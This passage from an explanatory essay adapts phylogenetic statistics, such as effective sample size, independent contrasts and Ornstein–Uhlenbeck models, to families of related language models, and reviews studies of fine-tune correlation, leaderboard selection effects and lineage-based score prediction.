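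However, 495 of those 499 contrasts compare fine-tunes of the same base, and only 4 compare bases. The slope therefore almost entirely estimates how the traits change together during fine-tuning. It applies to pretraining only if the traits are related in the same way there, which the theorem assumes but researchers often want to test. Only 4 contrasts measure the relation between bases, however many fine-tunes the researcher tests. Only those 4 are informative about a predictor that fine-tunes of the same base share, such as the number of parameters.

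There is a limit to how precisely the effect of a single event on an ancestral branch can be estimated. Ané's 25 plants include three parasitic species of the family Rafflesiaceae, which have gigantic flowers. She asked how precisely she could estimate a shift in flower size on the branch leading to them. The variance of the estimated shift is at least s²(t₁ + t₂/k₂), where t₁ is the length of the branch on which the shift happened, k₂ is the number of branches leaving the group's ancestor, and t₂ is the length of the shortest of these. More branches reduce the second term but not the first, because ordinary random change on the ancestral branch cannot be distinguished from a shift. The effective sample size was 2.72 for the shift and 3.98 for the root. Even with unlimited species, the chance of detecting such a shift stays below 100 percent. It depends mainly on how large the shift is compared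 with ordinary change on that branch.

For language models, the fine-tuning recipe can vary within a lineage, but pretraining data vary only between lineages. Suppose two of the five bases had a large amount of code in their pretraining text and three did not. Each lineage's average has a variance of 80 + 20/100 = 80.2, so the difference between the two groups' averages has a variance of 80.2 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 66.8 and a standard error of 8.2 points. The standard error would still be 8.2 points with 10,000 fine-tunes of each base.

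If half of each base's fine-tunes used recipe A and half used recipe B, the base's advantage or handicap would cancel, leaving only the fine-tuning variance of 20. With 250 models on each recipe, the difference would have a variance of 20 × (2/250) = 0.16 and a standard error of 0.4 points. An analyst who treated all 500 models as independent would report a standard error of about 0.9 points for both comparisons, which is a ninth of the correct value for pretraining data and more than twice the correct value for the recipes.

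The standard error of 0.4 points is correct only if the recipe helps every base equally. If its true effect varies between bases with a standard deviation of 2 points, estimating the average effect on bases in general from these five adds a variance of 2²/5 = 0.8. The standard error rises to about 1 point, and more fine-tunes of the same bases could not bring it below about 0.9.

### Other ways of counting

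*Degrees of freedom in interspecific allometry* (Smith, 1994) calculates a single effective sample size for a whole dataset. The method was designed for studies that relate body measurements across species. It estimates how much of a trait's variance lies at each level of classification, such as between families, between genera within a family and between species within a genus. It then multiplies each level's share by the number of groups at that level and adds the results. For the illustration, this gives 5 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2 = 104. Each fine-tune counts as a fifth of an independent observation because a fifth of the variance lies at the level of individual fine-tunes.

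Smith's count also equals the total length of the tree's branches divided by its height, a ratio that the biologists Emmanuel Paradis and Julien Claude proposed in 2002 as a number of degrees of freedom. Ané proves that when all tips are equally far from the root, this ratio is never smaller than the effective sample size for the mean. In the illustration it is 17 times as large, so a confidence interval for the mean based on Smith's count would be about a quarter of the correct width.

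Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, found the count for the mean unsatisfactory for a different reason. It measures information about an average, and he wanted to know how much independent signal a sample contains. His regression effective sample size predicts each tip's value from all the others and keeps the share of variance that the prediction misses. If v is the sum of these shares, then

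n_e = 1 + v(n − 1)/n.

Adding 1 ensures that even identical tips count as one observation. In the illustration, we can estimate a base's score almost exactly from 99 of its fine-tunes, but we can't estimate how the hundredth differs from the base. The prediction therefore leaves 20.2 percent of each score's variance unexplained, so v is 101 and the effective sample size is about 102. Each additional fine-tune would increase it further.

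Bartoszek also proposed a version based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing some scores reduces uncertainty about the others and can handle traits that are not normally distributed. It gives 85 for the illustration. He calls his formula for converting mutual information into a sample size temporary, and chose it partly because its results resembled those of the other measures. The three measures can still differ widely. On simulated trees of 50 species that branched at random, the version for the mean averaged 5.4, the regression version 11.5 and the mutual information version 14.6.

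Physicists and neuroscientists use the participation ratio to count how many dimensions a set of measurements really has. It is the square of the sum of the correlation matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. The eigenvalues are the variances of n uncorrelated combinations of the n scores that together carry the same information as the scores. The ratio equals n if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if one accounts for all the variance. Ané gives the eigenvalues for symmetric trees. The tree in the illustration has five eigenvalues of 80.2, one for each lineage, and 495 of 0.2, so its participation ratio is 500²/(5 × 80.2² + 495 × 0.2²) = 7.8.

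For equal-sized lineages, the participation ratio is n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ²], the same formula as for the mean but with ρ² in place of ρ. If scores follow a normal distribution with a known mean, the usual estimate of their variance is as precise as one from a number of independent observations equal to the participation ratio. The variance estimate from the 500 models is therefore about as precise as one from eight unrelated models.

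A more precise estimate is possible in theory, since Ané shows that the rate of change s², like a slope, can be estimated more precisely as n grows. But that estimate mostly measures the scatter among siblings and uses the branch lengths to infer how much the bases vary. In the illustration, this means multiplying the fine-tuning variance by four. If the assumed branch lengths are wrong, adding models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

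Lowering the correlation within lineages to 0.5 changes the counts as follows.

| Count | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 | With unlimited fine-tunes of the same five bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size for the mean | 6.2 | 9.9 | 6.25 or 10 |
| Participation ratio | 7.8 | 19.4 | 7.8 or 20 |
| Bartoszek's mutual-information measure | 85 | 99 | no limit |
| Bartoszek's regression measure | 102 | 253 | no limit |
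| Smith's count | 104 | 252.5 | no limit |
| Independent contrasts | 499 | 499 | no limit |

Even when half of the variance comes from fine-tuning, 500 models estimate the mean only as precisely as 10 independent models would. The effective number for the mean cannot exceed k/ρ, so it can be much larger than the number of bases only when siblings are barely alike. The regression measure and Smith's count both more than double, because they mostly measure how much fine-tuning varies. If a paper reported an effective sample size of 102 or 253 without naming the quantity, readers could trust its averages far too much.

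Some formulas need a sample size even when the analysis already includes the tree. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), used to choose between statistical models, adds a penalty of log n for each fitted parameter. Ané shows that this penalty is wrong for a parameter whose precision stays limited however large the sample, and that the penalty for the mean should be about log(1 + n_e). In the illustration, the penalty would fall from 6.2 to 2.0. Bartoszek tested the same idea on the AICc, a related criterion corrected for small samples. On trees of about 200 species, the observed and effective sample sizes gave the same results, but on small datasets the choice between them could change which model was selected.

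A much smaller effective sample size does not always change an estimate much. *Correcting for Phylogenetic Autocorrelation in Species Sensitivity Distributions* (Moore, Priest and colleagues, 2019) studied how toxic the insecticide chlorpyrifos is to 73 aquatic species. Correcting for ancestry cut the effective sample size to 38, but lowered the concentration expected to harm the most sensitive 5 percent of species only from 0.0491 to 0.0475 micrograms per litre. That concentration depends on the mean and standard deviation of the data. The correction did not change the mean, and it raised the standard deviation only from 3.10 to 3.12. Shared ancestry mainly affects how uncertain such an estimate is. Having 38 effective observations instead of 73 would widen a confidence interval for the mean by about 40 percent.

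Moore and colleagues used a formula designed for observations in a sequence, where correlation fades with distance. Its estimate has no upper limit, so it could seriously overstate the information in a few large lineages. The estimate can also exceed the number of observations. It was 14 for nine flowering plants exposed to the herbicide atrazine, because close relatives in that small sample happened to differ more than distant ones.

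### Traits pulled towards an optimum

Under Brownian motion a trait can drift any distance from its starting point. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model adds a pull towards a particular value, μ, which biologists call the optimum. The change in a trait Y over a short time dt is

dY = −α(Y − μ)dt + s dB,

where s dB is the random step of Brownian motion and α is the strength of the pull. When α is zero, only Brownian motion is left. The half-life, ln 2/α, is the time a trait takes on average to move halfway from its starting value to the optimum. Something similar could happen to language models if many developers fine-tune towards the same standard of behaviour, for example in how often a model refuses a request.

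The pull toward the optimum gradually erases the similarity that relatives inherited. If the root's value is a random draw from the trait's long-run distribution, the correlation between two tips is e^(−αd), where α is the strength of the pull and d is the length of the path between the tips. A stronger pull therefore makes tips more independent, as *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (2018) explains. Even so, a large sample does not necessarily reveal the optimum.

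Ho and Ané (2013), in *Asymptotic Theory with Hierarchical Autocorrelation*, proved that it would not. If all tips are equally far from the root and the tree's height is bounded, no method of estimation is certain to approach μ as the number of tips grows. They also gave a lower limit for the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate,

Var(μ̂) ≥ γ[e^(−2αT) + (e^(−2α(T − t)) − e^(−2αT))/k],

where γ = s²/(2α) is the variance that the trait settles at in the long run, and k, t and T have the same meaning as before. The first term remains even with unlimited branches at the root, because every tip inherits some of the root's own departure from the optimum.

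They simulated data on a tree of 4,507 mammal species, with γ set to 1. Estimates of the optimum had a variance of 0.90 with 10 species and 0.89 with all 4,507, so the full tree provided as much information as about 1.1 independent observations. The simulated pull was very weak, with a half-life of about seven times the tree's height. A stronger pull would have made the species more informative.

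The proof does not cover trees whose tips are at different distances from the root. If the root's value is fixed at y₀, a tip at distance h has an expected value of (1 − e^(−αh))μ + e^(−αh)y₀. Tips at different distances mix μ and y₀ in different proportions, so the two can be separated. Ho and Ané give an example in which half of the tips branch from the root at one distance and half at another, and μ can be estimated as precisely as the researcher likes with enough tips. The derivatives of a single base model form a tree like this if some were fine-tuned much more than others, and the base's own score is usually available as y₀. A researcher could then estimate the score that fine-tuning is moving that base's derivatives toward, but not whether derivatives of other bases are moving toward the same score.

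The strength of the pull, α, is also hard to estimate. Ho and Ané show that for symmetric trees, the estimate of the scatter among siblings gets more precise with more tips, while the estimate of α gets more precise with more parents. In the illustration, the estimate of the scatter draws on 500 models, but the estimate of α draws on only five bases.

Biologists disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015) simulated Brownian motion on 56,000 trees and tested whether the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model fitted significantly better. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the test wrongly favoured that model for 9.5 percent of 25-species trees that branched at a constant rate, and for 19 percent of those whose branching accelerated sharply towards the present. With 200 species, the figures fell to 5.5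 and 8.6 percent. Half of the published studies they surveyed had used 58 species or fewer. They advised against fitting the model to small trees and suggested that a tree needs more than 200 species for an acceptable error rate, though they hesitated to set a firm minimum.

Measurement error had a larger effect, which grew with the size of the tree. Error makes siblings less alike, and this shows up in the fitted model as a pull that has erased their inheritance. When Cooper and colleagues added error equal to 1 percent of the variance that builds up from root to tip, the test rejected Brownian motion for 25 percent of trees with 100 species and 85 percent of trees with 500. Benchmark scores easily contain that much error. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a standard error of 1 point on each score is 1 percent of the variance.

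Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Note on “A Cautionary Note”*, replied that the problem was relying on a significance test. Brownian motion is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model with an infinite half-life, so choosing an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model with a very long half-life is hardly a mistake. They repeated the simulations and examined the estimated half-lives and their uncertainty. In their worst case, trees of 25 species with a high extinction rate, the test wrongly rejected Brownian motion in 8 of 50 runs. In 7 of those 8, the range of plausible half-lives extended beyond the height of the tree, so a careful reader would have seen that the evidence for a strong pull was weak.

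They also pointed out that the earlier simulations used a single optimum, but biologists mostly use the model to ask whether species in different environments have different optima. That can work with very few species, and they cite a study of 12 tree frogs. Standard software can also account for measurement error, which reduced the problem in their own simulations.

The reply is convincing about significance tests, and its advice on measurement error is easy to follow for benchmarks, where the number of items gives a good estimate of the noise. But Grabowski and colleagues accept that half-life estimates are often inaccurate on small trees, and a collection of models can effectively be a small tree even when it has many tips. The 500 models in the illustration easily pass the 200-tip guideline, but that guideline comes from simulated trees that branch throughout their history, whereas the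 500 models include only five bases from which to estimate how quickly inheritance fades.

When the half-life is very uncertain, Grabowski and colleagues recommend stating conclusions for several fixed values of it. Ho and Ané's limit makes this easy to do for the mean. On the illustration's tree, a half-life of 1.24 times the tree's height gives siblings a correlation of 0.8, as before, but the five bases now have a correlation of 0.33 with one another through the root. The optimum then has at most 2.4 effective samples, compared with at most 6.25 for the mean under Brownian motion. Half-lives of 0.35 and 0.14 times the tree's height raise the maximum to 9.6 and 37. If the researcher cannot tell from the scores which of these half-lives is right, they should report the whole range.

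## Experiments that train related models on purpose

The correlation of 0.8 between fine-tunes of the same base in the 500-model illustration was an assumption. Researchers can measure such correlations if they train the related models themselves, because they then know where each branch starts and how much training happened along it.

### Eighty variants of four base models

A developer can test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before releasing one. Part of the best score is luck, and how much depends on how alike the variants are. To estimate the correlation between sibling models, Yang and Chen (2026) trained their own variants for *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, because developers rarely publish the losing ones.

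The study produced 80 related models. Sixty are supervised fine-tunes, which are trained to imitate example responses, with 20 each from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each fine-tuning run trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the base model's weights unchanged. The 20 variants of each base model differ in training set (one of four), adapter size, number of training steps (500 or 2,000) and random seed.

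Another ten variants of Qwen2.5-7B come from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The last ten are supervised fine-tunes of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, five with adapters and five with all weights updated. Every variant answered the same 15,361 items. Of these, 14,042 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

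The simplest way to compare two siblings is to correlate their right and wrong answers across all 15,361 items. The median of this pooled correlation is 0.90 for the supervised variants of Qwen2.5-7B, which makes them look like near-clones. But leaderboards often rank models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, so Yang and Chen wanted the correlation between the errors that the choice of items causes in that average. With G benchmarks of n_b items each, the covariance of two models' averages is

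Cov(s_A, s_B) = (1/G²) Σ_b Cov_b(X_A, X_B)/n_b,

where X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Cov_b is the covariance across the items of benchmark b. Dividing by the standard errors of the two averages gives what Yang and Chen call the score-matched correlation.

Score matching removes the resemblance that arises only because one benchmark is easier than the other for every model. It also stops the larger benchmark from dominating. A shorter test is noisier, so it contributes more of the error in the average. For the five 1.5B variants with all weights updated, GSM8K supplies 9 percent of the items but 91 percent of the variance. These variants' errors correlate at 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K, and the median correlation falls from 0.89 with pooled items to 0.46 with score matching.

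Despite its name, score matching does not pair models of equal accuracy. Yang and Chen paired models by accuracy in a separate analysis of the ten 1.5B variants. The 16 pairs with nearly equal accuracy had a median of 0.44, still far below the pooled median of 0.85 for all ten.

| Base and training | Variants | Pooled median | Score-matched median | Effective count for 20 siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
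| Mistral-7B-v0.3, supervised adapters | 20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised adapters | 20 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised adapters | 20 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO adapters | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all weights | 5 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised adapters | 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 2.2 |

On the same base, DPO left siblings much more alike than supervised fine-tuning did. It barely changed the model, with all ten DPO variants scoring between 71.9 and 72.1 percent on MMLU. However, the DPO runs used different data from the supervised runs, only the smaller adapter size, and at most 1,000 steps. The higher correlation may therefore be due as much to a shorter branch, meaning less change from the base, as to the training method.

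Yang and Chen also tested which training choices made the Qwen2.5-7B siblings more or less alike. Training on the same examples raised the pooled correlation by about 0.01, and using different adapter sizes lowered it by about 0.02. Siblings trained for different numbers of steps were not detectably less alike than siblings trained for the same number. Branch length could still matter, because the expected difference between two siblings depends on the sum of their branch lengths, and the analysis tested only the difference between those lengths.

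### Correlated errors and correlated abilities

The last column of the table applies the design effect, so 20 siblings with correlation ρ count as 20/(1 + 19ρ) models with unrelated errors. Averaging the scores of 20 supervised variants of Qwen2.5-7B reduces the noise from the choice of items about as much as averaging 1.7 such models. Using the pooled correlation of 0.90 would reduce that number to 1.1.

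In a study of models in general, the number of independent models depends on the correlation between the models' true abilities, as in the earlier illustrations. Neither number above measures this, because both are based on item errors, which disappear with unlimited items. Item errors can also be correlated without shared ancestry, because some items are hard for nearly every model. The Qwen2.5-7B variants had average score-matched correlations of 0.37 and 0.21 with two chat models from other lineages, so much of their 0.56 correlation with one another may not come from their common base.

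The scores allow a rough estimate of how strongly ability correlates within a lineage. On GSM8K, the 20 Llama variants scored between 50 and 56 percent, and the 20 Mistral variants between 35 and 41 percent. If the standard deviation within each group is about 2 points, the within-lineage correlation is about 0.97, and 20 variants of one base model count as barely more than one independent model. Two base models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the two groups' scores are clearly separate.

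The 1.5B base model scored 63 percent on GSM8K, and its fine-tuned variants scored from 14 to 41 percent. The variants' error correlations, at 0.42 and 0.46, were only a little lower than those of the Llama and Mistral variants, but their abilities varied much more. Error correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much ability sibling models share.

The error correlation also depends on what researchers treat as the random sample. Yang and Chen repeated the calculation for the five fully fine-tuned 1.5B variants, sampling MMLU's 57 subjects instead of its individual questions. The score-matched median rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Siblings tend to be strong and weak in the same subjects, so a different choice of subjects would raise or lower their scores together.

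Sibling models count as many more independent samples when private testing is used to pick the best variant than when their results are averaged. Each variant's error has a part it shares with its siblings and a part of its own. Averaging does not reduce the shared part, but when the best variant is chosen, each separate part adds another chance of a lucky result. Yang and Chen calculated how many independent attempts would require the same safety margin as 27 correlated ones, assuming that each variant's errors also correlate at 0.5 with those of the rival model. At a sibling correlation of 0.56, the 27 variants count as 14 independent attempts when the best is chosen, but as 1.7 when they are averaged. At a correlation of 0.86, they count as 4.8 and 1.2.

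Without accounting for private testing, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is significant at the 5 percent level. If the developer privately tested 27 variants correlated at 0.56, the lead must be 2.68 standard errors. Yang and Chen applied this correction to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The top model led the next developer's model by 2.61 standard errors. Assuming the same correlation, that lead is significant if the top model's developer tried five variants but not if it tried twenty. The correction could not affect most leads, because only 3 of the 394 between neighbouring models from different developers were significant even without it.

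### Splitting a pretraining run

Fine-tuning experiments measure only the outermost branches of the family tree. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied the deeper branches by comparing groups of models, called ensembles. They measured how much combining the predictions in each ensemble lowers the loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the text that comes next. Combining identical models doesn't lower the loss, so the size of the reduction measures how much the models disagree.

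One study grouped 72 ensembles of released models by how closely their members are related. In the closest group, the members differ only in the random seed used for pretraining. Other ensembles contain reruns with small changes to the recipe, and the loosest group pairs models that differ more in data, training or architecture, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. At 1 billion parameters, the fitted disagreement was 0.021 to 0.027 nats per byte (the unit of loss) for models that differed only in seed, and 0.029 for the Qwen pairs. These figures come from different model families, so small differences between them mean little. But within DataDecide, a set of models made for comparing training data, a single trend fitted both the ensembles whose members differed only in seed and those whose members differed in recipe. Most of the disagreement seems to come from rerunning pretraining, with changes to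 the recipe adding little.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found a similar pattern in the safety failures of 1B models. Failure profiles correlated at 0.779 across data recipes, 0.811 across pretraining runs of one recipe and 0.984 across post-training seeds of one run. The last correlation was high enough to match a model to its own pretraining run. For traits like these, placing separately pretrained base models on separate branches from the root is a reasonable approximation, even when they share training data. It may be a poor approximation for average scores, because both studies concern which predictions or prompts differ, and training data could still raise or lower the scores of a whole group of models together.

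Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on branch lengths, from an experiment that split pretraining runs partway through. They used their own small models, which read text one byte at a time and have up to 170 million parameters. They copied each model at one of four points in its original run and trained the copy on the same remaining text in a different order. At the end, they compared the disagreement between the original and the copy with the disagreement between two fully separate runs.

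The results convert approximately into correlations. If the final models vary around their average with variance σ², two models with correlation ρ have an expected squared difference of 2σ²(1 − ρ). The disagreement measure behaves like a squared difference when predictions are close, so sharing early training reduces disagreement by a fraction of roughly ρ. The design effect then gives the effective number of independent models for 20 models that split at the same point. The table covers the five largest of the six model sizes.

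| Training shared before the split | Disagreement lost | Loss if proportional to training | Effective count for 20 siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5–10% | 0.5% | 7–10 |
| 2.5% | 12–17% | 2.5% | 5–6 |
| 12.5% | 30–34% | 12.5% | 2.7–3.0 |
| 62.5% | 62–75% | 62.5% | 1.3–1.6 |

The counts apply only to an average over runs of one recipe, because an average over models in general would also include differences between recipes.

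Early training has a disproportionate effect, so the second and third columns differ. They would agree if branch length were proportional to the amount of training, as in the simplest Brownian motion model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues summarise the reduction in disagreement as 0.857f^0.445, where f is the fraction of training shared. By this formula, which is close to a square root, sharing half of the training removes about 63 percent of the disagreement. An analyst who sets branch lengths by training time would therefore make the shared part of the tree too short and overestimate how independent the models are.

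The formula cannot hold for models that share all of their training, because it predicts that 14 percent of the disagreement would remain between them. Each size also had only one original run and one independent run, so the ranges in the table do not reflect how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated.

Restarting pretraining from an early checkpoint therefore adds fewer independent models than it appears to. Twenty runs that share only the first 0.5 percent of training count as at most about ten independent runs, and the sharing saves almost no computing. Sharing an eighth of training saves more, but the runs then count as only about three independent ones.

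Adapters produced even less variety. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters from the checkpoint at 62.5 percent, and these pairs disagreed a quarter to half as much as copies whose weights could all change. Adapter training also used different optimizer settings, so restricting training to a small set of weights may not be the only cause.

### A trait that post-training can change

Models derived from the same base model can be nearly identical in one trait and very different in another. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four released derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B. One is Meta's Instruct model. Two come from different stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. The fourth is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, or training on another model's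 outputs.

Zhang and colleagues studied 1.6 million exchanges in which one model replied to a forum post and another replied to that reply. They counted how often the second reply contained any of 18 hedging expressions, such as "perhaps" and "might". The distilled model hedged in 34 percent of its replies to another copy of itself but in only 16 percent of its replies to the Tülu models. This 18-point difference is larger than any hedging gap they found among four models of similar size from different families.

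That comparison shows how much one model changes with its partner rather than how much siblings differ. Siblings can be compared more directly when they all reply to the same partner. In replies to Meta's Instruct model, Instruct itself hedged 40 percent of the time, the Tülu models 28 and 29 percent, and the distilled model 20 percent. Siblings can therefore differ by 20 percentage points in how often they hedge under the same conditions.

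The distilled model accounts for much of the effect. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the models in three-model panels differed in their use of hedging and two other kinds of expression, on a scale where zero means identical patterns. A panel from three different families scored 0.034. A panel of Llama siblings scored 0.251 with the distilled model and 0.005 when the second Tülu model replaced it. Without the distilled model, the siblings were much more alike than the models from different families. The distilled model also inherits from both its base model and its teacher, so it doesn't fit a simple tree in which each model has one parent.

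The measurements are fairly crude. For the Llama siblings, the word list agreed only moderately with an AI judge about which replies hedged (a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the other two kinds of expression, the word list and the judge hardly agreed. In a repeat with two Qwen2.5-7B derivatives, the distilled model's hedging stayed between 19 and 20 percent whichever partner it had. The evidence for the title's claim that recipe matters more than family therefore comes mainly from one model and one habit. It is still enough to reject a single set of branch lengths for every trait, so an analyst should estimate the phylogenetic signal separately for hedging and for mathematics, even on the same tree.

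### Few bases and short branches

Yang and Chen fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split models with up to 170 million. Correlations may change with size. Among released models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by roughly 24 to 37 percent. In the splitting experiment, the share of disagreement lost at the latest split fell from 75 percent in the second-smallest model to 62 percent in the largest. Extending either trend to a model like Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, would be risky.

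The fine-tuning was also short. Yang and Chen's longest runs used 2,000 steps of 16 examples, or at most about 33 million tokens (the units of text a model reads). A developer that continues pretraining on a large amount of code could change a model much more. Yang and Chen's supervised runs also used one collection of examples, so the siblings may be more alike than derivatives from independent developers, who choose different data and aims.

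The small number of base models is harder to overcome. Yang and Chen used four, two of them from the same Qwen2.5 series. That is too few to estimate how much abilities vary between base models, no matter how many variants of each they train.

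## What the scores and errors of released models show

Public leaderboards cover many more base models than anyone has trained for an experiment, along with thousands of their derivatives. But developers did not choose at random which base models to train further for which tasks. A developer who wants a model for mathematics may start from a base that is already good at mathematics, so differences between lineages reflect developers' choices as well as inheritance.

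### The base model as a common cause

Version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard lists scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, BBH contains hard reasoning tasks, and MATH Level 5 contains difficult competition math problems. The other three are GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) used these scores to study how abilities depend on one another, for example whether better instruction following makes a model better at mathematics. The base model is a confounder because a strong base raises both scores in all its derivatives. They therefore analysed the derivatives of each base as a separate group, which removes the base's overall advantage, as comparing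 siblings does in Felsenstein's method.

Their statistical model treats the six scores as weighted sums of a few hidden abilities, with the same weights for every base. Among the derivatives of one base, each ability z_i depends on the abilities that come before it in a fixed order, plus a part of its own:

z_i = Σ_{j<i} w_ij z_j + s_i ε_i,

where the ε_i are independent with variance 1. The strengths w_ij and s_i can differ between bases.

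The dataset covers more than 1,500 models. For the derivatives of four bases (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B), a chain in which general reasoning influences instruction following, which in turn influences advanced mathematics, fitted well. The link from instruction following to mathematics was about twice as strong in the Qwen lineages (weights of 0.54 and 0.59) as in the Llama lineages (0.27 and 0.31).

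Analyzing all models together can hide differences between those built on different base models. Principal component analysis looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the variation. Across the whole leaderboard, three combinations capture more than 95 percent, which would suggest that the same three abilities describe every model. When Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for eight common bases, five gave almost the same three combinations, but the scores of models derived from Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B varied in clearly different ways.

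Pooling also made predictions worse. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B derivatives and estimated them from the remaining data. Their errors were smaller when they used only the 332 derivatives of that model than when they used the whole leaderboard, which has almost fourteen times as many models.

The evidence for the causal chain is weaker than the case for the control. To test the link to mathematics, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on IFEval's own instructions. The MATH score rose from 23 to 28 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29 to 32 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3-8B it stayed at 5 percent, although the IFEval score rose from 12 to 50. The MATH score also has a weight of 0.77 in the fitted instruction-following ability, compared with 0.93 for IFEval, so part of the link may come from how the analysis defines that ability.

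With only four bases, the result may also depend on which ones the analysis includes. Jin and colleagues' blog post of the same title (2025) describes a check that added two more bases. The link from instruction following to mathematics still appeared, but what had looked like a general reasoning ability now looked like a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following.

The fitted strengths also suggest which abilities derivatives inherit. Among derivatives of one base, the part of instruction following that varies independently has a standard deviation of 16 to 24, on a scale close to percentage points, compared with 4 to 7 for the other two abilities. Jin and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines general reasoning, while later training readily changes instruction following. This is another reason to estimate phylogenetic signal separately for each trait.

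### Why architecture explains so little

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, divided the variation in scores on the same leaderboard among four labels: the benchmark, the model's architecture (the design of its network), the contributor who submitted the model, and its deployment type, such as chat model or merge. Each observation was one model's score on one benchmark. Their statistical model gives each label, and each combination of labels, a random effect.

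| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Combinations of labels | 27.3% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

Architecture explains much less of the variance in scores than benchmark does, but the benchmark share measures how much harder some tests are than others. That difference in difficulty moves every model's score in the same direction and doesn't affect which model ranks higher. Estimating how alike related models are means leaving out the benchmark effect and its interactions. Architecture, contributor, deployment type and their interactions then account for 27.2 percent of the variance, and architecture makes up about 15 percent of that. The average scores of two models that share only an architecture would therefore correlate at about 0.15 at most.

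The architecture share of 4.2 percent is far below the within-lineage correlation of about 0.97 that Yang and Chen's Llama and Mistral variants implied for school mathematics. The main reason is probably that models with the same architecture can have different ancestors. Jin and colleagues warn that many models use the Llama architecture without using Llama's weights, and one architecture can also include base models of very different sizes. Differences between these base models count towards the contributor effect, the combinations or the remainder instead of the architecture share, so the 4.2 percent does not estimate how much variation comes from ancestry.

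Hardy and colleagues recognise that leaderboard entries are not independent, because many are fine-tunes, merges or compressed versions of a few models. Their later analysis accounts for this with a random effect for each contributor. That effect can capture similarities among one team's models, but it cannot replace an effect for the base model, because two contributors who fine-tune the same base still produce related models, and one contributor may work with several unrelated bases.

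Hardy and colleagues also examined how scores relate to model size, letting the gain from extra parameters vary with all four labels and their combinations. The standard deviation of the gain between contexts was nearly as large as the average gain (the square of the average was only 1.12 times the variance). Benchmarks accounted for 30 percent of this variance, contributors for 17 percent and architectures for 13 percent. A single slope for size, fitted to thousands of entries, would therefore look very precise but describe few of the contexts well.

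### Predicting scores from parentage

If derivatives inherit their scores, knowing a model's parents should help predict its scores. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* on up to 2,934 models and about 21,000 items from the same six benchmarks.

The analysis began with matrix factorization, which online shops use to recommend products. It describes each model u by a short list of numbers m_u and each benchmark item i by a list x_i. The predicted probability of a correct answer is σ(m_u · x_i), where σ turns any number into a probability. The method fits the lists to the known answers and then uses them to predict the missing ones. It has no way to determine the list for a new model with no known answers.

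Tamura and colleagues added a penalty for differences between relatives,

½ Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²,

where A_uv is 1 if one of the two models derives directly from the other and 0 otherwise. A merged model has a link to each of its parents. The penalty pulls a child towards its parents and, through them, towards more distant relatives. It has the same effect as assuming Brownian motion with all branches the same length, however much training each step involved.

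In the best case, which Tamura and colleagues obtained on certain tasks, adding the lineage links raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by 7 to 10 percentage points over methods without them. This gain measures neither how much closer the predicted scores came to the true ones nor how much of performance is due to inheritance. In a hypothetical case, a rise in the correlation from 0.70 to 0.80 would increase the share of variance that the predictions account for from 49 to 64 percent.

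The lineage method outperformed a neural network that used each model's architecture, type and number of parameters. This suggests that parentage provides information these labels lack, which fits the small architecture share in Hardy and colleagues' results. Tamura and colleagues also report that ten known answers per model were enough for predictions nearly as good as the best.

### Items that favour particular families

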